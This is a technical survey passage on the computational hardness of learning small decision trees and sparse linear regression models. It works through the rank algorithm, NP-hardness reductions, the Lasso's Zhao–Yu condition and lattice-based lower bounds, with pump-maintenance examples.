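Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, proved the theorem that papers on tree learning usually cite first, but their problem has no labels to predict. It resembles the problem of a mechanic who has a list of n possible faults and a set of yes/no tests, and who knows how every test turns out for every fault. The tree must identify the exact fault, so each fault has its own leaf, and the aim is to minimize the average number of tests. The proof uses tests that each pick out at most three faults. The best tree applies one three-fault test after another, and it reaches the lowest conceivable average only if some of the available groups of three together contain every fault exactly once. Deciding whether such groups exist is a standard NP-complete problem.

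Adler and Heeringa (2005), in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, showed that a fast algorithm can come closer to the best tree when the task is to identify items than when it is to classify labelled records. For identifying items, always choosing the test that splits the remaining items most evenly gives an average number of tests within a factor of ln(n) + 1 of the lowest. With labelled records, there are only two labels, many records can share a leaf, and the aim is to have few leaves. In this case, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tree within a factor of c·ln(n) of the smallest, for any constant c.

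The alarm table from the previous section, with its one sound pump that set off no alarm, also shows why the labelled problem is hard. In any tree that fits the table, each failed pump leaves the sound pump's path at an alarm the failed pump set off. The alarms along that path therefore form a cover, as they did for rule lists, and the smallest tree has one more leaf than the smallest cover has sets. Pitt and Valiant credited an unpublished manuscript by Angluin with showing that learning the smallest tree from random examples is hard.

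### Size and rank

The size of a tree is its number of leaves. Six new pumps give a table to work with:

| Pump | Hot | Serviced | Noisy | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |

This tree of size 4 fits it:

- Hot?
  - Yes: serviced?
    - No: failure
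    - Yes: no failure
  - No: noisy?
    - Yes: failure
    - No: no failure

The rank of a tree measures how much it branches on both sides. A leaf has rank 0. A question has the higher of the ranks of its two subtrees, or one more than their rank if they are equal. In the tree above, "serviced?" and "noisy?" each have two leaves below them, so they have rank 1. Since both subtrees of "hot?" have rank 1, the whole tree has rank 2. A rule list with 40 one-condition rules has 41 leaves but only rank 1, because one side of every question is a leaf.

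A tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves, by induction on the size of the tree. A single leaf has rank 0, so the bound holds. In a larger tree of rank r, either both subtrees of the first question have rank r − 1 or one of them has rank r. In the first case, each subtree has at least 2^(r−1) leaves, so together they have at least 2^r. In the second, the subtree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves by itself. A tree with s leaves therefore has rank at most log₂ s, so a 16-leaf tree has rank at most 4.

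### A search by rank

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989), in *Learning decision trees from random examples*, introduced rank and showed that for any fixed r, trees of rank at most r are learnable in time polynomial in n. Their algorithm takes a table and a limit r, and either returns a fitting tree of rank at most r or proves that none exists:

1. If all the records have the same label, return a leaf with that label. If the labels differ and r = 0, report failure.
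2. Pick a reading that varies among the records, split the table by it, and search each half for a tree of rank at most r − 1.
3. If both searches succeed, join the two trees under a question about that reading and return the result.
4. If only one succeeds, search the other half again with the limit r. Join the trees if this works. Otherwise report failure for the whole table, without trying any other reading.
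5. If neither succeeds, return to step 2 with another reading, and report failure when none are left.

Step 4 saves most of the computation. A tree of rank r that fits the whole table also fits each half, so if no such tree fits one half, none fits the whole table, whichever reading comes first. Step 5 is safe because at least one subtree below the first question in a rank-r tree has rank at most r − 1. If both searches fail for a reading, that reading can't be the first question.

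On the six pumps, the algorithm finds no tree with r = 1, because each reading splits the table into two halves that both have mixed labels. With r = 2, suppose it starts with "serviced". Among the unserviced pumps (1, 4 and 5), the hot ones failed and the cold one did not, which gives a subtree with two leaves. Among the serviced pumps (2, 3 and 6), the only hot one is sound, but the two cold ones have different labels. Step 4 therefore searches the cold pumps again, with the limit 1 instead of 0, and splits them by "noisy". The finished tree has five leaves, although a four-leaf tree exists. The algorithm guarantees the lowest rank, which is 2 for both trees, but not the smallest size.

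With limit r, the algorithm takes n^O(r) steps. Each call with limit r makes at most 2n calls with limit r − 1 and one more with limit r, on a table with one fewer reading. A chain of calls at the same limit is therefore at most about n long, and each unit of rank multiplies the work by about 2n². A user who doesn't know the rank can try r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the target has s leaves, the algorithm succeeds by the time r reaches log s, after n^O(log s) steps, which is quasi-polynomial when s is polynomial in n.

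The output can be almost as large as the running time. In a tree of rank r over n readings, one subtree of the first question has rank at most r and the other at most r − 1, and both have n − 1 readings left to ask about. Adding up the largest possible numbers of leaves gives

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,r)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i readings out of n. With 100 readings and a 16-leaf target, r is at most 4 and the sum is 4,087,976. The engineer may have promised the algorithm a pattern that fits on an index card and get back a tree with a million leaves.

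*On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees* proves that the same sum is the VC dimension of rank-r trees, so the guarantee for this algorithm also requires millions of records. If a learner could search 16-leaf trees directly, the sample bound for finite classes would require only about 990 records at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler point out that Rivest's result on rule lists is the case r = 1 if each allowed condition is treated as a feature. Their algorithm also learns some patterns that are not small trees. It takes time n^O(log² n) when one rule set of polynomial size describes the failures and another describes the sound pumps.

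### The smallest tree

An algorithm can find the smallest tree by solving each subproblem once. Each path in a tree leads to a group of records that share certain readings, such as the hot, unserviced ones, and each group corresponds to an "and" rule. If all the records in a group have the same label, its smallest tree is a leaf. Otherwise the algorithm tries splitting the group on each remaining reading, adds the sizes of the smallest trees for the two resulting groups, and keeps the lowest total. This dynamic program starts with the most specific groups and works up to the full table, considering up to 3^n groups for n readings. With 40 readings, that is about 10^19 groups. Exact solvers for real data, discussed later, are designed to skip most of them.

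Dynamic programming takes 2^O(n) time even if the smallest tree has only a few leaves. A learner is strictly proper if its tree is no larger than the target, and weakly proper if its tree may be larger. Dynamic programming is strictly proper. The rank algorithm is weakly proper but much faster, and the paper that introduced it lists producing smaller trees as its first open problem. If the target has s leaves and depth only O(log s), dynamic programming can be faster while remaining strictly proper, because it needs to consider only groups with O(log s) fixed readings. It then finds a tree of size s in time n^O(log s).

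### Lower bounds for random examples

Successive hardness results for weakly proper learners have allowed larger and larger output trees. Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp (1996) showed that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a tree within a constant factor of the smallest possible size. Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2009) ruled out polynomial-time learners that output trees of any size, assuming that satisfiability (SAT) has no randomised subexponential-time algorithm. In both results, the learner sees only random labelled examples from a distribution chosen by the proof.

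*Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) raised the bound to n^Ω̃(log log s), for targets with s = n leaves and allowed error ε = 1/n. The result assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which says that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for SAT. The exponent grows extremely slowly, but it eventually exceeds any constant. The bound holds even if the target depends on only log s features and the learner may output a set of "and" rules instead of a tree.

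The proof again starts from set cover, but replaces each feature with a block of ℓ features. If k sets cover every element, the target depends on at most kℓ features, so a tree with 2^(kℓ) leaves can represent it. If every cover needs more than k′ sets, any rule set that approximates the target well has more than exp(Ω(k′ℓ)) rules. A modest difference between k and k′ becomes an exponential difference in size.

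Koch and colleagues strengthen the lower bound to n^Ω(log s), which matches the running time of the rank algorithm, under a natural conjecture about set cover. The conjecture is that no algorithm much faster than trying every combination of k sets can distinguish inputs with a cover of k sets from inputs whose covers all have at least a constant fraction of k·ln N sets, where N is the input size. For strictly proper learners, they prove the same bound for certain small values of s, assuming only the exponential time hypothesis.

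In these 2022 results, the learner receives a circuit that computes the target and a program that generates inputs from the distribution, so it can evaluate the target on any input. But the target has to agree with a small tree only on inputs that the distribution produces, and its values on other inputs may not fit any small tree. A lower bound for this learner also applies to one that sees only random examples, because that learner has less information. The bound doesn't apply to the usual query setting, where the target agrees with a small tree on every input, so a query anywhere is informative.

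*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 bound as a result about uniformly distributed inputs and concludes that some quasi-polynomial growth is unavoidable in that setting. The bound doesn't support this conclusion, because its proof constructs a special distribution for each set cover problem.

Koch and colleagues also show that it is hard even to decide whether a shallow tree exists. Given the circuit and the generator, an algorithm still needs time exp(d^Ω(1)) to distinguish a target that is a tree of depth d from one that no tree of depth up to order d log d predicts much better than chance. This result again assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis.

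### Hardness with queries

The set cover proofs do not work if the learner can ask for the label of any input. The target in those proofs is the "or" of the alarms in the smallest cover, so the label of a pump for which only alarm 5 rang would reveal whether alarm 5 belongs to that cover. To simulate such a learner, the reduction would have to supply this label, which it can do only if it has already solved the covering problem.

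There were reasons to expect that queries would make small trees learnable. Bshouty's 1993 algorithm uses queries to learn any small tree in polynomial time, if it may output a formula with three layers of "and" and "or". The only NP-hardness proof for learning with queries was Feldman's theorem on rule sets. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) then showed that finding a tree no larger than the target's is NP-hard for some constant allowed error, under a distribution constructed in the proof. The theorem holds even when a small tree gives the target's value on every input and the learner receives a description of the distribution and the whole target written out as a larger tree. Since Bshouty's algorithm learns the same targets quickly, the hardness comes from requiring such a small tree as output.

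The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, the problem of finding the fewest vertices of a graph that touch every edge. For example, in a path with four vertices and the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, vertices 2 and 3 touch all three edges and no single vertex does, so the smallest vertex cover has size 2. The edge-indicator function has one feature per vertex, recording whether that vertex is present. Its value is 1 if the vertices present are exactly the two ends of an edge, and 0 otherwise. For the path, it equals 1 on the inputs 1100, 0110 and 0011, and 0 on the other thirteen.

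A vertex cover gives a tree for this function. The tree first tests vertex 2 and, if it is absent, vertex 3. If both are absent, no edge can be present, so the value is 0. If vertex 2 is present, the tree checks that exactly one of its neighbours, 1 or 3, is present and that vertex 4 is absent. If vertex 2 is absent and vertex 3 is present, only the edge 3–4 is possible, and two more tests check for it. This tree has ten leaves.

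Conversely, every tree for the function contains a vertex cover. If a tree tested only vertex 2 on the input 0000, whose value is 0, then the input 0011, whose value is 1, would reach the same leaf. The path for 0000 must therefore test at least one end of every edge, so it is long if the graph needs a large cover. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, Koch and colleagues prove that a cover of size k gives a tree with at most k + m + mn leaves. If every cover has at least k′ vertices, every tree has at least k′ + m leaves.

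These bounds are too loose to determine the cover size. A star with three edges also has four vertices, and its centre alone is a cover. The upper bound for the star is 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 leaves, while the lower bound for the path is 5. Koch and colleagues therefore add ℓ extra blocks of n features to the function. The upper bound becomes (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn and the lower bound (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m), so the mn term no longer matters once ℓ is large. With ℓ = 100, the star has a tree with at most 416 leaves, and every tree for the path has at least 505.

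The reduction can answer a query about the edge-indicator function using only the list of edges, without finding the smallest cover. The same holds for the enlarged version.

A learner is also allowed some errors, so the proof needs a distribution on which every small tree errs noticeably. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, give a simpler construction than in their 2023 proof. Their distribution uses the inputs on which the function equals 1 and the neighbouring inputs, where changing one feature has changed the value. For the edge 1–2 of the path, these neighbours are 0100, 1000, 1110 and 1101. A tree that skips tests to save leaves misclassifies some of these inputs. Koch, Strassle and Tan also show that a tree with few such errors can be repaired by adding only a few leaves, so it can't be much smaller than an exact tree. With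 the star and path above, allowing 1 percent error lowers the minimum for the path from 505 to 493, still well above 416.

### Amplification by XOR

The 2023 theorem left open whether a fast learner with queries could find a tree at most twice as large as the smallest. Koch and colleagues ruled this out in 2024 by combining copies of the function. The combined function takes r separate sets of features, applies the original function to each, and outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of the results, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

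If one copy has a tree of size s, the combination of r copies has a tree of size s^r, built by attaching a tree for the second copy to each leaf of the first copy's tree, a tree for the third copy to each leaf of the result, and so on. Koch and colleagues prove that this construction is close to optimal for the functions they use. If each copy needs s′ leaves, the combination needs nearly (s′)^r, if the allowed error is small enough. The ratio between the path and star sizes is 505/416, or about 1.21, for one copy. It rises to 1.47 with two copies and exceeds 10 with twelve.

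The full proof starts with graphs for which it is NP-hard, for some constant δ, to tell whether there is a cover of size k or the smallest cover has size (1 + δ)k. A constant number of copies raises the ratio of tree sizes above any chosen constant C while keeping the construction polynomial. So for every constant C, it is NP-hard for a learner with queries to find a tree at most C times as large as the target's, at an allowed error that depends on C. Earlier theorems about XOR were too weak for this argument because they gave a lower bound of the form (s′)^(cr) with c below 1, and even a tiny loss in the exponent would eliminate such a small initial difference.

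More copies give a larger ratio but also a larger function, so the conclusion needs a stronger assumption about SAT. If SAT has no randomised quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, no polynomial-time learner with queries can guarantee a tree within a factor of 2^((log s)^γ), for any constant γ below 1. This factor grows faster than any power of log s but more slowly than any fixed power of s.

### Uniform inputs

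All of these hardness proofs use a specially chosen distribution of inputs. If every combination of readings is equally likely instead, a learner can ignore deep leaves for the same reason that it can ignore long rules. In a tree with s leaves, at most a fraction ε of the inputs reach leaves below depth log(s/ε), so the learner can cut the tree off there. Mehta and Raghavan (2002) combined this observation with dynamic programming to obtain a learner that needs only random examples, runs in time n^O(log s) for constant ε, and outputs a tree of size s.

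A learner with queries can do better, because it can measure how much each reading matters. The influence of a reading is the probability that the target's value changes when the reading is replaced by a fresh coin toss. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) analysed the greedy method that always splits on the most influential reading. For constant ε, this method reaches good accuracy with a tree of size s^O(log s), and for some targets it can't use a much smaller tree.

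The four-leaf tree for the six pumps shows how influence can mislead. Suppose the target is this tree and the inputs are uniform. Each of the three readings affects the prediction half the time, and redrawing a reading at random changes it half the time, so all three have influence 1/4. But starting with "hot" leads to four leaves, while starting with "serviced" leads to six, because both halves must test "hot" and "noisy".

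In *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) therefore try several influential readings at each question instead of committing to one. To show that a few candidates are enough, they prune the target's tree. They delete any question that has influence at most τ on the part of the target below it, and keep whichever of its two subtrees fits better. The pruned tree is no larger than the original, differs from it on at most a fraction τ·log s of the inputs, and contains only questions about readings with influence above τ.

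The influences of all the readings on an s-leaf tree add up to at most log s, so at most (log s)/τ readings can have influence above τ. For s = 16 and ε = 0.1, setting τ = ε/log s = 0.025 gives at most 160 candidates for each question, even if the table has a million columns. Searching the candidates to depth about log s takes time poly(n)·s^O(log log s) for constant ε. When s is polynomial in n, this is n^O(log log n), which Blanc and colleagues call almost polynomial. The output tree has at most s leaves.

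The algorithm also works in the agnostic setting, where it finds an s-leaf tree whose error is within ε of the best. But nobody knows an efficient agnostic learner for arbitrary distributions, even for "and" rules. The rank algorithm has no agnostic guarantee because it is only guaranteed to be correct when the labels are error-free.

Removing the membership queries would be difficult. In the statistical query model, where a learner receives only estimated proportions, learning s-leaf trees under uniform inputs requires at least n^Ω(log s) estimates, whatever form the output takes. For monotone targets, however, the 2021 algorithm needs no membership queries, because it can estimate influence from random examples.

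Checking whether a shallow tree exists is also easier under the uniform distribution. Blanc, Lange and Tan give an algorithm that distinguishes trees of depth d from targets that are far from every tree of depth O(d³/ε³). It runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and nearly linear in n.

### Less uniform inputs

Uniform inputs are unrealistic partly because most readings are not "yes" half the time. A product distribution lets each reading have its own probability of being "yes" but keeps the readings independent. Moakhar and colleagues extended the analysis of the greedy method to all product distributions, for a learner that has both queries and random examples. Their bound depends on the best tree's depth and its average depth, which is the average number of questions needed to classify an input. For a balanced tree, where both equal log s, the greedy tree has size at most (e/ε)^(log² s).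 Their version of the method doesn't require s or the depth to be given in advance.

This bound is very weak in practice. For a balanced 16-leaf tree and ε = 0.1, it allows about 10^23 leaves. For lopsided trees, it can exceed 2^n, the number of leaves in a tree that tests all n readings on every path. For example, a rule list that tests all n readings has depth n and, under uniform inputs, an average depth of about 2, so the bound is at least e^(2n). The theorem's contribution is to show that quasi-polynomial growth for balanced trees doesn't depend on uniform inputs.

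Independence remains the stronger assumption. Hot pumps are often noisy, and a factory that services its pumps late may also run them hard. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, allow for some of these dependencies. Suppose the pumps come from two factories, the table records which one, and the readings are independent within each factory. A tree with a single question then splits the distribution into two product distributions. Their theorem converts a polynomial-time learner for some family of distributions into a learner for any distribution that a tree of depth d splits into members of that family. Fixing some of the readings must not take a distribution out of the family or a target out of its class. The new learner runs in time n^O(d), needs 2^O(d)·poly(n) examples, and tolerates noise if the original does. The depth d measures how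 complicated the distribution is and does not depend on the size of the target.

The new learner from Blanc and colleagues considers candidate splits of the distribution, runs the original learner on each part of a training sample, and keeps the combination that predicts best on a separate test sample. An earlier method from 2023 instead tried to discover how the distribution splits, which required requesting samples from chosen parts of it. Blanc and colleagues prove that random examples don't contain enough information to discover the split. The separate test sample is essential because a wrong split can give the original learner data from a distribution for which it has no guarantee, and high accuracy on the training data then wouldn't guarantee accuracy on new data.

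If the original learner outputs trees with at most s leaves, the combined model is also a tree, with at most 2^d·s leaves. But the theorem applies to learners that use random examples, whereas the almost-polynomial algorithm needs queries unless the target is monotone. So for trees in general, the theorem doesn't yet extend the best result for uniform inputs to realistic tables.

### Gaps between the bounds

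The gaps that remain depend on what the learner can see and how large its tree may be:

| Inputs and access | Output | Fastest known learner | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution, random examples | Tree of any size | n^O(log s) | n^Ω̃(log log s), or n^Ω(log s) under the set cover conjecture |
| Any distribution, queries | Tree of the target's size | 2^O(n) | NP-hard, even within a constant factor |
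| Any distribution, queries | Tree of any size | n^O(log s) | Only for trees near the smallest size |
| Uniform, queries | Tree of the target's size | poly(n)·s^O(log log s) | Open |

For random examples, the rank algorithm is probably close to the best possible, although the evidence for a matching lower bound depends on an unproved conjecture about set cover. The 2022 bounds are also proved for ε = 1/n, so they don't rule out faster algorithms that accept, say, 10 percent error. With queries and an arbitrary distribution, a polynomial-time learner might still exist that squares the size of the tree, turning a 100-leaf target into a tree with 10,000 leaves, because the 2024 theorem excludes only smaller factors. Koch and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that the rank algorithm is optimal even for learners with queries, but known results are far from proving this.

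Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm uses queries to learn small trees in polynomial time under uniform inputs, but it outputs the sign of a polynomial. In *Open Problem*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) ask whether a polynomial-time learner can output a tree, not necessarily a small one. They suggest choosing about log log s levels of the tree at once. If only polylogarithmically many choices for those levels were worth trying, the running time would fall from s^O(log log s) to a polynomial in s. Influence alone may not be enough to identify those choices, and they ask whether a measure that considers several readings together could identify them.

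## Linear models that use few features

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It can predict a yes/no label or a quantity, such as the cost of a pump's next repair. An engineer can read a model with ten weights but probably not one with a hundred, so she may ask for a sparse model, which here means one with at most k non-zero weights. Finding the best weights under this limit is NP-hard, though a computer can find them almost at once without it. A fast method called the Lasso often finds a good sparse model, and its success depends mostly on how the features are correlated.

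### Choosing the subset

Suppose a table X has m records and d features, y lists the repair costs, and θ lists the weights. Least squares chooses θ to minimize ‖y − Xθ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the recorded costs and the predictions. Setting the derivatives to zero gives d linear equations in d unknowns, which a computer solves in roughly d³ steps.

If the model may use only k features, least squares still gives the best weights for any given subset, but the learner also has to choose the subset. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 features out of 100. A computer that fits a million subsets per second would take 200 days to try them all, and about 8 billion years if there were 1,000 features to choose from.

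Natarajan (1995) proved in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* that it is NP-hard to find the fewest non-zero weights that keep the error ‖Xθ − y‖ within a given limit. According to *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, his proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem that Hyafil and Rivest used for decision trees. The task is to decide, given 3q elements and a collection of groups of three, whether some q of the groups contain each element exactly once.

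A simple reduction turns each element into a record and each group into a feature. The feature equals 1 for the three elements in its group and 0 for the others, and y is 1 for every record. An exact cover gives a perfect fit with weight 1 on each of its q groups. Conversely, suppose a model with q non-zero weights has ‖Xθ − y‖ below 1. Then every element belongs to at least one group with non-zero weight, because otherwise its prediction would be 0 and the error would be at least 1. The q groups therefore contain all 3q elements, and since each group has only three, no two overlap.

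NP-hardness doesn't rule out an algorithm that is slow but still much faster than trying every subset. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression*, showed that no such algorithm exists if the weighted clique conjecture holds. The conjecture is that, in a graph with d vertices, finding the set of k vertices, all joined to each other, with the lowest total edge weight takes time d^(k−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as d grows. Sparse regression with k of d features would then take that long too, for every fixed k of at least 4, so an algorithm with running time d^(k−0.01) would refute the conjecture. The best earlier lower bound was about d^(k/2).

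The reduction makes each vertex a feature. An edge of weight w becomes a record with the value 2√w for the edge's two ends, 0 for all other features, and y = √w. A few extra records force the model to use exactly k features with coefficients close to 1. The prediction for an edge is 0 if the model uses neither end and 2√w if it uses one, and the squared error is w in both cases. If the model uses both ends, the prediction is 4√w and the squared error is 9w. The total squared error is therefore a constant plus eight times the total weight of the edges inside the chosen set. Each pair of vertices without an edge also gets such a record, with a very large w, so the best k features form the k-vertex clique with the lowest total edge weight.

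These are worst cases, and solvers for real data, discussed later, can often skip most subsets.

### How the Lasso avoids the search

The Lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, drops the limit on the number of non-zero weights and charges for their total size instead. It minimizes

(1/2m)‖y − Xθ‖² + λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This function is convex, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck, and standard methods minimize it in polynomial time.

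The penalty also makes many weights exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, the Lasso moves every least-squares weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.5, least-squares weights of 3, −1.5 and 0.2 become 2.5, −1 and 0. Each feature's weight depends only on that feature and y, so there is no need to compare subsets of features. When features are weakly correlated, an irrelevant feature picks up a little of the effect of the relevant ones, but its weight is still zero as long as the amount it picks up stays below λ.

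Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out how much correlation the method tolerates. Take an irrelevant feature and find the combination of the k relevant features that best predicts it, with coefficients b₁, …, b_k. Let s₁, …, s_k be the signs (+1 or −1) of the relevant features' true weights. The condition is

|b₁s₁ + … + b_k s_k| < 1

for every irrelevant feature. If it holds with some margin, the probability that the Lasso finds the right features with the right signs approaches 1 as records accumulate. If the sum stays above 1 for some feature, no way of setting λ achieves this.

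If no two features have a correlation above μ in absolute value, the sum is at most kμ/(1 − (k−1)μ), which is below 1 whenever μ < 1/(2k − 1). This allows correlations up to 1/3 with two relevant features but only about 0.05 with ten. The rule is stricter than necessary because it uses only the size of the correlations, and their pattern also matters. For example, if every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, the condition still holds with ten relevant features.

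### Three features that mislead the Lasso

Suppose a pump's repair cost, measured from its average, is exactly x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is temperature and x₂ is vibration. The two are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Loudness has no effect on the cost but follows both of them:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent of the other two, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum in Zhao and Yu's condition is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails. One unit of weight on loudness does nearly the same work as ⅔ of a unit on temperature and ⅔ on vibration, and the penalty charges less for it. With unlimited records and no noise, the Lasso gives these weights:

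| λ | Temperature | Vibration | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The Lasso uses all three features when λ is below 1/3, and only loudness when λ is from 1/3 up to 4/3. It doesn't select the correct pair for any positive λ, but a search over the three possible pairs finds it. If the cost were x₁ − x₂ instead, the two coefficients would cancel and the Lasso would select the correct pair.

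Keeping only the two largest weights corrects the first row of the table but not the second, so a small λ helps here. When the costs are noisy, however, λ must be large enough to suppress chance correlations, and a small λ is safe only with many records.

### Prediction error and the restricted eigenvalue

An engineer who wants good predictions may not mind if a model uses loudness in place of temperature. To study this weaker aim, suppose y = Xθ* + w, where the target θ* has at most k non-zero weights and w is random noise with variance σ² in each record. The prediction error of a hypothesis θ̂ is (1/m)‖Xθ̂ − Xθ*‖², the average squared difference between its predictions and the target's on the records in the table.

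Guarantees for the Lasso usually assume a restricted eigenvalue condition. In words, any change to the weights that falls mostly on k features must noticeably change the predictions. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, state it as

(1/m)‖Xv‖² ≥ γ‖v‖²

for every vector v that satisfies Σ_{j∉S}|v_j| ≤ 3Σ_{j∈S}|v_j| for some set S of k features. The largest γ for which this holds is the restricted eigenvalue constant of X. Uncorrelated features with mean square 1 have γ = 1. In the loudness example, adding weight to temperature and vibration while taking it from loudness barely changes the predictions, and γ is only about 0.057.

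If computing time doesn't matter, trying every subset gives prediction error of order

σ²k log d / m

for any table X. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a thresholded Lasso, which runs the Lasso and then keeps the k largest weights. Its bound, for suitably scaled features, is of order

(1/γ²) · σ²k log d / m

With γ = 0.057, the extra factor is about 300. This dependence on γ seems unnecessary. If a table has two identical columns, moving weight from one to the other changes no prediction, so γ is 0 and the bound is useless, but the duplicate column doesn't make it harder for a sparse model to predict well.

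### When the hypothesis must be sparse

Zhang and colleagues proved that the factor 1/γ² is nevertheless the price of fast computation when the hypothesis may have only k non-zero weights. For a wide range of values of γ, they construct tables on which every polynomial-time learner of this kind has, for some target, an error of at least order

(1/γ²) · σ²k^(1−δ) log d / m

where δ can be any positive constant. Apart from the slightly smaller power of k, this matches the thresholded Lasso. The theorem assumes that polynomial-time programs cannot solve NP-hard problems even with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the input. As Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, point out, the proof again starts from exact cover by 3-sets, so it needs no assumption about typical instances.

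Allowing a few more than k features doesn't remove the difficulty. An algorithm by Axiotis and Sviridenko finds a model whose squared error is at most ε above that of the best k-feature model, but it may use O(kκ) features. Here κ is the restricted condition number, the largest value of ‖Xv‖² divided by the smallest, over sparse vectors v of length 1. If κ is 34, as in the loudness example, and k is 10, the model may use several hundred features, which is too many for someone who wanted ten.

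Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026) showed in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* that, if the small-set expansion hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee O(kκ^c) features for any constant c < 1. The hypothesis is that no fast algorithm can distinguish graphs in which some set of k vertices has almost no edges leaving it from graphs in which nearly all the edges from every such set leave it.

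In the reduction, each vertex becomes a feature. A record for each vertex gives a lower error when the feature's weight is near a positive value, and a record for each edge penalizes any difference between the weights of its two ends. An edge inside the chosen set adds no error if both ends have the same weight, but an edge that leaves the set adds error because it joins a positive weight to a zero. The total error can therefore be low only if few edges leave the set. The proof also has to exclude somewhat larger sets, because the learner may use more than k features. A Gemini-based automated system at Google found the proof, and Lin and colleagues verified and edited it.

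Another assumption about the table is that it has low rank r, meaning that every feature is a weighted combination of the same r columns. *Relax-and-Sparsify Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Ridge Regression* (Yi and Li, 2026) studies this case for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Choosing the best k features remains NP-hard even when r = 2, but low rank makes approximation easier. Yi and Li solve a convex version of the problem that has an optimal solution with at most r + k − 1 non-zero weights. Replacing the limit k with k − r + 1 gives a solution with at most k. When k is at least r, its penalized error is at most k/(k − r + 1) times the lowest possible, or 1.25 times for r = 3 and k = 10.

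### The link to lattices

The tables of Zhang and colleagues are specially constructed, but Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*, give evidence that random data can also be hard when the features are strongly correlated. They use a variant of a lattice problem called bounded distance decoding. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors, and the problem is to find the lattice point near a given point that is close to the lattice. Cryptographers rely on this problem being hard for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The variant that Gupte and colleagues use, in which every multiple is +1 or −1, is less studied.

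The reduction converts a choice of signs into a choice of features. With 20 basis vectors and k = 4, it splits the signs into four blocks of five. Each block has 2^5 = 32 possible sign patterns, and each pattern becomes a feature, giving 128 features. Extra records force the model to use one feature from each block, with weight 1, and these four features determine all 20 signs. The other records are random Gaussian measurements of the resulting lattice point, so a regression that predicts them well identifies the point.

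Babai's rounding algorithm, a standard decoding method, writes the given point as a combination of the basis vectors and rounds each multiple to the nearest allowed number. It tolerates less noise when the basis vectors are nearly dependent, much as the Lasso predicts worse when the table's columns are. Gupte and colleagues show that an algorithm that predicts better than the Lasso can be used to decode more noise than Babai's method, but only if it improves the Lasso's factor from 1/γ² to less than 1/γ. Their theorem therefore gives no evidence against smaller improvements.

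Some methods can first replace a bad lattice basis with a better one, and a preconditioned Lasso does something similar for certain tables with correlated features. But for some bases, making such an improvement would solve lattice problems that researchers believe to be hard.

### When the hypothesis may use every feature

All these hardness results apply to learners that must output sparse models. For three "and" rules, dropping the output requirement made learning possible in polynomial time, because the learner could use clauses instead. In sparse regression, ordinary least squares on all d features also runs in polynomial time, but it needs about d records. If only k features matter, far fewer records should be enough, but no known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with so few on every table, even when it may use all the features.

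These are the number of records that each method needs for a small constant prediction error, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on noise:

| Method | Records | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset | k log(d/k) | About d^k | None |
| Least squares, all features | d | Polynomial | None |
| Lasso | (k log d)/γ | Polynomial | γ not too small |
| Lasso | (sum of absolute target weights)² · log d | Polynomial | Target weights not too large |

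The plain Lasso has a factor 1/γ here, where the thresholded version had 1/γ², because it may keep more than k features.

Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024) give evidence in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* that no fast algorithm can learn from as few records as best-subset selection, whatever the form of its output. They argue that a fast algorithm needs roughly k² records when k² is below d, where k is the number of features the model uses and d is the number available. With k = 50 and d = 100,000, best-subset selection needs about 380 records, their lower bound for fast algorithms is about 2,500, and least squares needs about 100,000.

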